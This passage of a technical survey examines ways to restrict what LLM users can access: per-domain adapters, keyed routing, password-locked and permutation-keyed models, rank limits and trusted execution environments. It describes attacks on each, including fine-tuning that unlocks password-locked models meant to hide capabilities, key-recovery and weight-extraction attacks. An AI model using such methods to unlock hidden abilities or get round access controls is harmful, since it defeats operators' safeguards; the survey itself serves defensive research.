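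The UGI varied much more, reaching about 0.50 on SimpleQA but staying close to zero on PubMedQA. For PubMedQA, an algorithm had sorted similar articles into ten groups, and one group's adapter did about as well as another's. The SimpleQA gap comes from questions that the adapters had trained on. Llama's adapters answered 55% of those correctly, but only 2% of new questions. The low score on new questions is acceptable for arbitrary facts such as Rivera's salary. But dividing the data can weaken general skills. On new WMDP questions, Llama scored 49% with separate adapters and 60% with one adapter trained on all the data.

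Neither measure would reliably detect a partial leak. Jayaraman and colleagues treat an accuracy gap above 0.2 as sufficient evidence that access control is working. Suppose authorised users get 55% of payroll questions right and unauthorised users get 30%, while a model that never trained on payroll would get 5%. The gap is 0.25, so the system passes, although unauthorised users are getting many answers they shouldn't. A high DDI shows that the right adapter ran, but other adapters may have been active too. A more direct test would compare the unauthorised user's responses with those of a model that never trained on the restricted domain.

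### What happens with two clearances

Jayaraman and colleagues then gave each user two domains. These are the accuracy gaps for Llama, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Mistral gave similar results. On PubMedQA, where the researchers used other measures of quality, every gap was again close to zero. They describe Activate's decline beyond two domains as catastrophic. Merge declined more slowly, and Union still worked with more than four domains. These declines make the system less useful but don't expose anything, because only permitted adapters contribute to the answer.

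AdapterSwap had already shown how severe the loss can be. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on the second half of each page. For the first column of results, the system withheld the correct adapter and used the best of the others. For the remaining columns, the user had access to every adapter, and the system applied the one, two or three the retriever ranked highest.

| Base model | Correct adapter withheld | Top one | Top two | Top three |
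|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

On three of the four models, a fully cleared user whose request used two adapters got worse predictions than a user denied the correct adapter. The retriever ranked the correct adapter in the top two for 82% to 88% of pages and first for only 69% to 81%, so using two adapters included the correct one more often, and the retriever wasn't the cause.

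### Why averaging two adapters fails

Suppose a clerk is cleared for payroll and the engineering wiki and asks what Rivera earns. The public model scores the wrong answer, "80", at 3 and the right answer, "84", at 0. The payroll adapter adds 4 to "84". The wiki adapter was never trained on salary questions, so its effect on them is uncontrolled. Here it adds 2 to "80". With both adapters active, "80" scores 5 and "84" scores 4, so the model gives the wrong answer.

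| Adapters in use | Score for "80" | Score for "84" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 80 |
| Payroll only | 3 | 4 | 84 |
| Average of both | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Sum of both | 5 | 4 | 80 |

Averaging the payroll and wiki adapters applies half of the payroll adapter's correction and half of the wiki adapter's error, while adding them applies both in full.

Real networks are also nonlinear, which can make the damage worse. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its input is −1 in the public model, and the payroll adapter raises it by 2, so the neuron outputs 1. Half of the adapter's change raises the input only to 0, so the neuron outputs 0, the same as in the public model. The next layer then receives an input unlike any that occurred in either adapter's training, and the same thing can happen there.

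Union, a single adapter trained on two domains together, worked well, so the adapters aren't simply too small. The loss comes from training adapters separately and then combining them. The GRAM modules of Roland and colleagues, which were trained alongside a shared core, also worked together without this loss.

### Does the angle between adapters matter?

One common theory is that adapters interfere when their weight changes point in similar directions. If so, keeping the changes at right angles to each other, or merging them with more attention to direction, should reduce the interference. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in PermDoRA (2026) using DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the direction of a weight change from its size.

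The paper compares ordinary averaging with a geometry-aware merge, which averages the directions and sizes of the adapters' changes separately. Suppose two adapters change a pair of weights by (3, 0) and (0, 1). The ordinary average is (1.5, 0.5), which is closer to the larger change's direction. The geometry-aware merge counts both directions equally and uses the average size of 2, giving about (1.4, 1.4).

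The geometry-aware merge did not consistently improve on ordinary averaging. On SimpleQA with two domains, Llama scored 0.53% with both methods, and Mistral scored 1.24% with ordinary averaging and 1.23% with the geometry-aware merge. Results with three domains were almost the same. The angle between two adapters helped predict how similar the two methods' scores would be, but not how good those scores were.

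Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the adapters' changes being nearly collinear, or pointing in almost the same direction. But they measured average cosine similarities of only 0.15 for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral, which correspond to angles of about 82 and 84 degrees. Since merging failed even with the changes almost at right angles, these measurements are better evidence against the overlap theory than the explanation the paper gives.

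The scores are so low that they reveal little about which merging method is better. On three SimpleQA domains, Llama averaged 0.7% without a domain adapter and 12.4% with the right one. The merged adapters scored 0.5%, no better than no domain adapter. Because both methods lost the entire gain, the test can't show whether one would preserve more of it if merging partly worked. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the paper's main comparison of single adapters puts the SimpleQA gain at only about one percentage point.

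Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that interference probably arises in the nonlinear representations that all adapters share. The neuron in the earlier example shows how this could happen, and the results are consistent with this explanation. But they reached it mainly by ruling out the angle between weight changes as the cause. To test it directly, someone would need to compare activations with one adapter and with several, and find where they diverge.

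They also interpret the DDI in the opposite way to Jayaraman and colleagues. They treat any score above 0.5 as a privacy problem, and their adapters scored 0.65, while Jayaraman and colleagues treat a score near 1 as success. The DDI reflects how strongly the active adapter favours its own training data. A high score is reassuring to an auditor checking that the payroll adapter ran for the payroll clerk, but it is a concern if people who may use an adapter shouldn't be able to find out which individual records trained it.

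### Choosing one adapter without leaking

To avoid the damage that combining adapters does, an operator can choose the most suitable one for each piece of text. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to do this without training a router. The method compares the lengths of the vectors that the adapters would add, because an adapter tends to produce a larger output on text that resembles its training data.

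Computing every adapter's full output would be slow. In SEQR, all the adapters share one random matrix A, which stays frozen, and each domain trains only its own B. The operator factors each B in advance into QR, where R is a small square matrix and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying by Q doesn't change a vector's length, so

‖BAx‖ = ‖QRAx‖ = ‖RAx‖.

The server computes Ax once and then needs only each adapter's small matrix R. At rank 8, R has 64 numbers, while B has 32,768 for a layer with 4,096 outputs. Choosing among 1,000 adapters therefore takes about 64,000 operations, compared with 33 million for an earlier method.

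Some adapters produce large outputs on any text, so the raw lengths need adjusting. Fleshman and Van Durme found that one adapter had the largest average output on every dataset in their tests, so they subtract each adapter's average length on its own training data and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for both the wiki and payroll adapters. If the wiki adapter's output has length 5.0 and its average is 6.0, its score is −2.0. If the payroll adapter's output has length 3.1 and its average is 3.0, its score is 0.2. The server chooses payroll even though its output is shorter.

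On ten language tasks with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SEQR achieved 93.5% of the correct adapter's accuracy, compared with 67.5% for averaging all ten adapters. The tests measured accuracy and speed but not secrecy, so the argument for secrecy depends on the design. SEQR scores each adapter using only the shared random matrix and numbers from that adapter's own domain. If the server scores only the permitted adapters, restricted records cannot influence which one is chosen, a property that AdapterSwap's retriever lacks.

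SEQR still uses one adapter at a time in each layer, which doesn't help when a single answer needs facts from two domains. *AC-LoRA* describes a corporate chatbot that chooses among permitted adapters by comparing the question with the documents each adapter was trained on. If several match, it merges their responses using the similarity scores from that comparison, again without training a router.

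An adapter can also cover much less than a domain. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues confine what the model learns from each training sequence to a small set of parameters. An operator can then include or exclude individual documents for each query, even when the server processes several queries together. This method removed documents effectively in their tests on a standard unlearning benchmark.

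### A key in the prompt

In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) divide adapters by what each is allowed to reveal. Their system, LOCKET (LoRA-Oriented Control via Keyed Entry Tokens), is unrelated to the Locket that He and colleagues introduced in 2025.

In LOCKET, an organisation trains several adapters on the same private records under different policies. It trains one on the full text and another on a version in which software has masked names, email addresses and other personal details. It can train a third with differential privacy. A small gating module checks whether the first token of the prompt is a valid key. If it is, the module selects the matching adapter; otherwise, it selects one that protects personal details.

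Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested LOCKET on emails from the energy company Enron, European human rights cases and Yelp reviews, with models of one to eight billion parameters. The gate chose the right adapter every time. With a valid key, perplexity was close to that of a model fine-tuned on the raw text, and without one, the model leaked much less personal information. The gate's choice depends only on the first token, so a user without a key can't change it with a clever prompt.

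The scheme still has weak points. Any detail that the masking software misses goes into the adapter that serves people without a key. A stolen key works until the organisation revokes it. Like other run permissions, the gate protects only a hosted service. Parts of an adapter that the gate did not choose might still run, as Huang and Singh found with their switched LoRA adapter.

An ordinary lookup table on the server could match keys to adapters without training. It could also keep the credential outside the prompt, as Huang and Singh do.

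### Steering a shared model by role

Other researchers leave all the knowledge in shared weights and change how the model uses it for each role. Steering alters the model's activations as it runs, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream, so that the model answers one user and withholds the same information from another. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this for several classes of user without further training. *Permit* (2026) presents another method that intervenes on internal representations, intended for organisations with many roles and levels of permission.

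A related approach trains a generative model to answer or refuse according to the user's role. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares this approach with separate classifiers that decide whether a role may make a request. The generative model was about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at these decisions, and its additional mistakes were mostly refusals of permitted requests.

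The case for steering is that privileged knowledge is too entangled with general ability for anyone to divide the parameters cleanly. This is a serious objection to dividing a finished model, but a weaker one to using adapters, because the operator separates the records before training and never has to find them in the weights. Steering suits organisations whose roles overlap in complicated ways, since it doesn't require combining adapters. But like a filter, it leaves restricted data in the shared weights, so it fails the non-interference test.

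## Can one set of weights hold several access levels?

An adapter is a separate file, which the operator can store, load or withhold. Some researchers instead want one set of weights to give different users different abilities. The simplest way is to put a password in the prompt. The model answers as well as it can when the password is present and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models like this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether an auditor could uncover hidden abilities.

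Fine-tuning removed the locks easily. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, training on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer gives the model less to learn from. Separate passwords for separate subjects didn't help much, since fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some very small models from the start of training, and unlocking these took two to four times as much data. The researchers made no special effort to strengthen the locks, so a developer who did might make them harder to remove.

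*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea for access control. The key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt. During training, the model learns to prefer answering medical questions fully when the key is present and refusing them when it is absent. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned this almost perfectly, and with the key its medical answers scored 92.5, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It also refused medical questions with all 30 wrong keys tested. That test was easy to pass, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of this length. An attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't need the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system has only two access levels and one fixed key.

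Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system in *sudoLLM*. Software subtly changes each query according to the user's rights, and the model is trained to release sensitive information only when those changes signal that the user is authorised. They intend it to supplement other safeguards. All three methods leave the weights undivided, so only the model's trained response to the signal separates authorised requests from the rest.

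### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) describes a Tiered Language Model, whose key is applied to the weights instead of being included in the prompt. The model is a single file of weights that anyone may download. Without the key, it runs as an ordinary public model. The key is a secret list of components to swap, and after the swaps the same weights form a different network with abilities that the public one lacks. The design is meant to keep a run permission in force after an open release.

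The key moves about 5% of the parameters, called the tier parameters. Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two MLP neurons from different layers, along with their input and output weights.

Suppose that the residual stream is a single number, h, which starts at 1. Neuron P adds 3 × max(0, h − 1) to it, and neuron Q adds max(0, h). The public model has P in layer 1 and Q in layer 2, and the key swaps them:

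| Arrangement | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public (P, then Q) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Keyed (Q, then P) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

No weight has changed value, but the output has gone from 2 to 5. The swap has to be between layers to change the output, because two neurons in the same layer both receive h = 1 and the layer would output 2 in either order. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes the same property in full-sized models, where reordering the neurons inside one MLP doesn't change the model's function.

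The idea has a precursor in image recognition. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) showed how a spy could smuggle a secret network out of a company inside an innocent one. Its method, TrojanNet, shuffles the individual weights within every layer, using a permutation generated from a key. One network with four keys learned four image tasks and scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on that task alone. The paper also proves that deciding whether any permutation unlocks a given task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't guarantee that a particular network is hard to crack.

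They also found that a permutation can contain knowledge by itself. They took a network trained only on a different set of photographs and rearranged its weights to resemble those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10. El Feghali and colleagues avoid this by generating a random key before training, so the key contains no private knowledge and all of that knowledge has to be in the released weights.

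### Training two arrangements at once

A developer can't add a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements of the weights from the beginning.

During pretraining, the same public text runs through the model twice, once in each arrangement. Write S for the tier parameters and R for the rest, and L_pub and L_key for the losses in the public and keyed arrangements. The two groups of parameters follow different gradients:

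- S follows ∂L_key/∂S.
- R follows ½ ∂L_pub/∂R + ½ ∂L_key/∂R.

The public arrangement uses S, but its loss does not affect how S changes. Lowering that loss therefore requires the arrangement to depend mainly on R, which prepares it for the second stage, when private data will change S.

In that stage, the training code freezes R, applies the key and trains S on the private data. Since S also runs in the public arrangement, the changes could damage the public model. The loss therefore includes a penalty:

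loss = L_key(private text) + β · KL(original public model ‖ current public model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the original public model gave two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the current one gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. El Feghali and colleagues calculate it on public text and set β to 0.1 in their main experiments.

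Gradient routing lets the operator switch off the privately trained parameters, but a Tiered Language Model runs them for every user, though in different positions. The design therefore fails non-interference. If Rivera's salary changes in the private data, S changes, and the public model's probabilities shift slightly. The penalty keeps this shift small but doesn't eliminate it. The salary is protected by the difficulty of extracting it from the weights without the key, which is closer to encryption than to isolation.

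### Spanish, instructions and 400 biographies

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text, then added three kinds of private ability to the keyed arrangement.

They trained the larger model on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement improved steadily at Spanish and stayed stable in English, while the public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish or get worse at English. When asked to continue a sentence about the capital of Spain, the model in its keyed arrangement wrote coherent Spanish about a city in the province of Madrid but never named the capital. In its public arrangement, it repeated fragments of the prompt.

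Next they trained the larger model to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. The final rates add up to roughly 100%, so the judge may have compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, the rates measure the gap between the arrangements, not how good either one is.

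The last test most closely resembles a company's private records. The smaller model learned the age, profession, hobby and salary of 400 invented people. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it. This is strong evidence against an obvious leak, but the test counts only the model's most probable answer. If private training had raised the probability of someone's true salary from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the score without the key would still have been zero.

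Running both arrangements at every step of pretraining doubles the computation, but running the keyed one at every twentieth step adds only about 5% and worked nearly as well. The smaller public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If both increases apply at once, pretraining takes about 11% more computation.

### A small key and a large secret

A key says only which components to swap, so it can be much smaller than an adapter. El Feghali and colleagues compared it with a LoRA adapter containing 1% as many parameters as the model, which learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement at the smallest size:

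| Model size | Key | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 5.9 KiB | 3 MiB |
| 650 million | 12.7 KiB | 11 MiB |
| 100 billion | 266 KiB | 1.9 GiB |

The key sizes are calculated for the most compact possible encoding, and the files the researchers used are larger. The last row is a projection, since they trained no model near that size.

A small key is as easy to leak as it is to send to authorised users. A leaked key unlocks every downloaded copy, and the developer can't revoke it. An adapter that the developer withholds takes more storage, but the public file contains nothing to unlock. El Feghali and colleagues object that withheld adapters keep outside researchers from studying the whole model and that serving many adapters is complicated. Those are good reasons to prefer a key for a paid feature, but a withheld adapter is safer for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

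### Attacks on the key

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all with access to the full set of weights.

To simulate an attacker who knows part of the key, the researchers applied random portions of the correct swaps to the model that had learned the biographies, with 100 random draws for each portion. Recall stayed close to zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. If each correct guess had raised recall a little, an attacker could have worked out the key one swap at a time.

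Another attacker has half of the biographies and no key, and fine-tunes the public arrangement on them to try to recover the rest. The model learned the 200 biographies it was shown but recalled nothing about the other 200 people, even after 100 passes. Models that had never seen any of the biographies gave the same result. This is encouraging, because Deeb and Roger recovered most supposedly unlearned facts with a similar attack. El Feghali and colleagues contrast the result with the quick unlocking of password-locked models, but the two tests hide different things. Training on a few good programs can restore a general programming skill, whereas training on one person's salary doesn't help a model recover another's. The researchers did not run this attack on the models that had learned Spanish or instruction following, which would have been a fairer comparison.

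In the remaining attack, the attacker tries to find the tier parameters themselves. Private training tends to leave these smaller than their neighbours, especially in the MLPs. An attacker who knew how many components the key moved could identify about 54% of them by size alone, but would still have to work out which component swaps with which. Ten known components can be paired off in 945 ways, and real keys move far more than ten.

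A developer could also reveal the tier parameters by accident. Private training changes only S, so anyone who has the model from before and after that stage can compare the files and see exactly which parameters belong to S. The swaps would remain secret, but an attacker would have far fewer possibilities to search. Access to the original weights has already broken a similar defence, which hides a fine-tuned model by permuting its weights. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) proves that an attacker with the original model can usually undo the permutation exactly.

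El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof and did not try several attacks, including a structured search for the permutation and an analysis of the model's activations. A search may be easier than the number of possible keys suggests. The keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary English, so an attacker could test candidate arrangements on public text, without any of the private data. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the experiments use Spanish and invented biographies as stand-ins for capabilities that models of this size don't have.

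### Three tiers from three keys

The same method can provide several levels of access. Each key moves a separate set of components, and a user at level i applies keys 1 to i. El Feghali and colleagues built a three-level version of the smaller model, with German at the first level, Turkish at the second and Spanish at the third. They trained the levels one at a time, on two billion tokens each, and added penalties to protect the public model and the languages already learned.

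Each level learned its language and retained it through later training, and the public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005. For comparison, the loss differed by about 0.34 between the 180-million and 650-million-parameter models. Using three levels also weakened the trace in the weights, and the best overall attack based on size found 41% of the tier parameters.

A user at the third level always gets German and Turkish as well as Spanish. Although the keys don't overlap, the model never ran with the third key alone in training. Pretraining covered only four of the eight possible combinations: no key, the first, the first two, and all three. The other four would probably work badly, as the random swaps in Qwen-3-8B did.

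### Rank as a level of privilege

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, use a different kind of level. They published their design, the Nested Least-Privilege Network, in January 2026. It limits how much of each weight matrix a request may use. The method replaces a matrix W with a sum of simple terms in a fixed order, and a privilege setting g decides how many of them count:

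W(g) = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_g a_gᵀ

Each term takes the dot product of the input with a and adds that multiple of b to the output. As with a LoRA adapter, the number of terms limits the rank, so W(g) has rank at most g.

Here is an example with a 3 by 3 matrix:

- b₁ = a₁ = (1, 1, 0)
- b₂ = a₂ = (1, −1, 0)
- b₃ = a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

With all three terms, W multiplies the first two numbers of any input by 2 and leaves the third unchanged. For the input (3, 1, 5), the dot products are 4, 2 and 5, and the output depends on g as follows:

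| g | Terms added | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 4, 0) + (2, −2, 0) | (6, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 4, 0) + (2, −2, 0) + (0, 0, 5) | (6, 2, 5) |

At g = 1, the first two outputs are always equal and the third is always zero. At g = 2, the first two can differ, but the third is still zero. A prompt can't change this, because the missing terms take no part in the computation. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the underlying method, reports that in the trained layers checked, the output directions available at a lower rank lay inside those available at a higher one.

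Simply dropping terms from a finished model ruins it well before the rank gets low. Rauba and colleagues therefore start from a standard factorisation of the original weights and fine-tune the terms. At each step, the training code computes the loss L at the maximum rank, r, and at one lower rank, g, chosen at random. It then minimises

e^(−s_r) L(r) + s_r + e^(−s_g) L(g) + s_g,

where each s is a learned number that sets how much its rank counts. Adding s to the total stops the training from making every loss look small by giving it almost no weight. After this fine-tuning, the models' predictions got worse only gradually as the rank fell.

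### Who decides the rank

Rauba and colleagues divide the system into a monitor, an allocator and an enforcer. The monitor gathers information about a request, such as the prompt and the user's role. The allocator turns this into a value of g, and the enforcer runs the model with g terms. An operator can change the allocator's rules without retraining the model.

They tested several allocators on simple true-or-false puzzles. One kind begins at the lowest rank and raises it whenever the model is unsure. If the model's preferred answer has a probability of 0.6, for example, its uncertainty is 0.4, and the allocator tries a higher rank if that exceeds a threshold. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the question of whether one string of letters contains another. They are averages over three target levels of accuracy:

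| Allocator | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 76% | 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen on sample questions | 92% | 597 |
| Raise the rank step by step when unsure | 89% | 291 |
| Jump to full rank when unsure | 90% | 859 |

Raising the rank step by step nearly matched the fixed rank's accuracy while using half the rank on average, although difficult questions required running the model several times. This is a sensible way to use no more of a model than a task needs, but it doesn't control access, because the allocator chooses the rank based on difficulty, not credentials. A difficult virology question from someone without clearance would get a higher rank than an easy one. To enforce permissions, the operator would have to set a maximum g for each user and apply it before the allocator uses uncertainty to choose a rank.

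The results also show that rank is a poor measure of what a user can do. Llama-3.2-1B lost almost none of its ability at the lowest rank, 6% of the full one, and still scored between 96% and 98% on all three puzzles. At the same proportion of its full rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 71% on comparing the lengths of two strings, where guessing would score 50%. An operator would need to test every model at every rank to know what that rank permits.

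### Suppressing one subject

To suppress a subject, Rauba and colleagues gave each MLP matrix in a small model its own rank and searched for a useful combination. They do not assume that a particular rank corresponds to a particular capability. Lowering a single matrix's rank usually had little effect on exam scores, but a few matrices mattered much more for some subjects than for others.

Starting from these, an automated search added one reduction at a time and kept the most promising combinations. It scored each combination by the average accuracy on the subjects to keep, minus twice the average accuracy on the subjects to suppress. It also applied a large penalty if any subject to keep lost more than one percentage point. The search found one setting that suppressed chemistry and another that suppressed both chemistry and biology. Rauba and colleagues report no loss on the other subjects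 they tracked, including physics and mathematics.

This result is better than earlier attempts to switch off neurons in finished models would suggest. However, the model has only half a billion parameters and limited knowledge of chemistry to begin with, and the result measures performance on exam questions. Rauba and colleagues warn that new prompts or fine-tuning may restore suppressed abilities.

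The researchers tested whether lowering the rank removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to ignore a puzzle about matching brackets and write a poem about the moon. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the puzzle's answer from the activations in the model's last layer. At ranks of 512 and above, the probe found the answer even though the model did not give it, but at ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than guessing.

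This is good evidence that a very low rank prevents the computation, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. But at those ranks the model could no longer solve the puzzle even when asked normally. The chemistry setting, by contrast, reduces only some of the matrices and leaves the rest of the model working, so chemistry knowledge could still be present in the activations. The same kind of probe could test for it.

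### Why a ladder doesn't fit most permissions

With a single value of g, each level includes all the terms of the level below it. This suits an organisation whose clearances run from confidential to secret to top secret, but most permissions aren't nested. A payroll clerk and a chemist, for example, need different material, and neither should automatically get the other's.

Suppose that in the 3 by 3 example the first term serves everyone, the second holds chemistry and the third holds payroll. Setting g = 2 gives a chemist the first two terms. A payroll clerk needs the first and third, which would give (4, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (4, 4, 5), but no value of g produces that output, and g = 3 gives the clerk chemistry as well. With three restricted subjects, nested levels allow only four combinations of access, while independent permissions require eight. El Feghali and colleagues' tiers have the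 same limitation, but GRAM's independent modules don't.

Even when access levels form a ladder, with each level adding terms to those of the level below, a higher level isn't guaranteed to answer every question at least as well, because each added term changes the output. A model could in principle answer some questions correctly at g = 2 and wrongly at g = 3, so an operator can't assume that testing the highest level covers the levels below it.

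Giving each matrix its own rank partly removes the restriction that access levels be nested. One setting can reduce the rank of an early layer and another that of a late layer, so that neither setting includes the other. An operator could then store a short list of ranks for each combination of permissions. But each list needs its own search and tests, because two reductions that are harmless separately may do damage together. Rauba and colleagues, for example, ran a separate search for the combination of chemistry and biology. As with other ways of dividing a finished model, no setting satisfies non-interference.

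Rank limits protect only a hosted model because, as El Feghali and colleagues point out, they assume that the operator controls how the model runs. Anyone who has the complete file can set g to its maximum without a key or fine-tuning. A developer could publish only the first g terms of each matrix, but authorised users would then need the missing terms and could copy them once they received them. To let those users run the missing terms but not copy them, the developer would have to keep the terms on its own servers or in protected hardware.

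## Can some of the weights be kept where the user cannot read them?

When a model runs on a customer's own computer, the customer can normally read its weights, because the owner of a machine can read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to let the customer run the model without reading the weights. It is an area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, cannot read. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are common versions. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside, so the developer can check the program before sending it the key that decrypts the weights. A TEE hides the values of the weights, whereas the keyed models of El Feghali and colleagues leave every weight readable and hide only the arrangement.

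### Why the whole model doesn't fit

On ordinary devices, the TEE covers the main processor but not the GPU. Its memory is also small, often about 128 MB, while a model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that on a desktop computer, the image classifier ResNet18 processed 289 images a second on the GPU and 7.7 inside SGX. For language models, *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that running everything inside a TEE takes 112 times as long.

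Designers therefore put part of the model in the TEE and the rest on the GPU. They aim to make the model as hard to copy as one kept entirely in the TEE, so that an attacker could learn only from its answers. Even keeping the whole model in the TEE doesn't stop someone from training an imitation on those answers.

### Shielding selected layers

The simplest designs put a few layers in the TEE. If it holds the last layer, the GPU sends it one set of activations and the TEE returns the answer. If it holds the first layers, it sends activations to the GPU. Little data moves between the two, so most of the added time comes from slow computation inside the TEE.

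Zhang and colleagues tested five partition designs on image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker had a public model like the one the developer had started from, and could collect answers equal to less than 1% of the training data. These are the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of image:

| What the TEE holds | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% |
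| The last layer | 87.6% |
| The first four layers | 93.9% |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.6% |
| Only the nonlinear steps, with other weights scrambled | 91.6% |
| Small private slices (described below) | 31.4% |
| The whole model | 19.9% |

Across twelve pairings of models and datasets, copies of the five partitioned designs were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model. Copies of an unshielded model were on average 4.3 times as accurate.

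The partitions failed because developers divided the models after training, when the private data had already changed every layer. Shielding more layers helped, but four of the designs had to put an average of 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE to match full shielding. The amount needed was also hard to predict. When the TEE held the last layers of ResNet18, 37% of the computation was enough for one dataset, but the other three needed 100%.

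### Private slices on a public backbone

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It takes a public model as a fixed backbone and adds small private layers, called slices, between the backbone's layers. Only the slices learn from the private data. The training code then removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The TEE holds the remaining slices and the backbone's nonlinear steps, which together make up about 5% of the computation on average. Private data never influences the weights outside the TEE, as with an adapter on a frozen model.

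The slices sit throughout the network, so data has to pass between the TEE and the GPU at every linear layer of the backbone. To hide the data, the TEE adds a random mask before sending it to the GPU. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 and the true input is 3. The TEE adds a mask of 10 and sends 13. The GPU returns 26, and the TEE subtracts 20, the mask's known effect, to get 6.

With TEESlice, the desktop computer processed 47 to 65 images a second, depending on the dataset. That is six to eight times as fast as running ResNet18 entirely inside SGX, but four to six times slower than running it unprotected. Zhang and colleagues report larger speedups for another classifier, VGG16, but that comparison involves two different networks because TEESlice replaces VGG16 with a ResNet18 backbone.

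These speeds don't include preparing the masks. Calculating a mask's effect takes as much computation as running the layer itself, so the TEE or the developer has to do it in advance. Some systems save time by preparing a few masks and mixing them in new proportions for each request. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that reusing masks this way is unsafe. They recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and their attack also worked at 405 billion parameters. Without this shortcut, a language model needs new masks for every protected layer and every token.

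For language models, LoRA adapters are the natural parts to keep private. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the delay caused by keeping all of them in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which has to exchange data with the GPU throughout the network. Its system shields only the adapters that matter most to someone copying the model and leaves the others on the GPU. This reduces the delay but no longer cleanly separates private weights from public ones, because the exposed adapters also learned from private data. An adapter that contributes little to a stolen copy could still contain private information, such as a person's salary.

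### Scrambling the weights outside

Another approach gives the GPU the private weights in scrambled form. Suppose a layer has two columns of weights, (3, 1) and (2, 5). For the input (1, 2), its outputs should be 5 and 12. The TEE doubles the second column and swaps the two, so the GPU holds (4, 10) and (3, 1) and returns 24 and 5. The TEE halves the 24 and swaps the results back to get 5 and 12. For every scrambled matrix, the TEE sends activations to the GPU and receives the results, and some systems also periodically send the GPU newly scrambled weights.

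*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five such schemes on language and image models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and all five failed. The attacker's copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no protection. The schemes failed because reordering and rescaling columns doesn't change their directions, which fine-tuning had left close to those in the public model.

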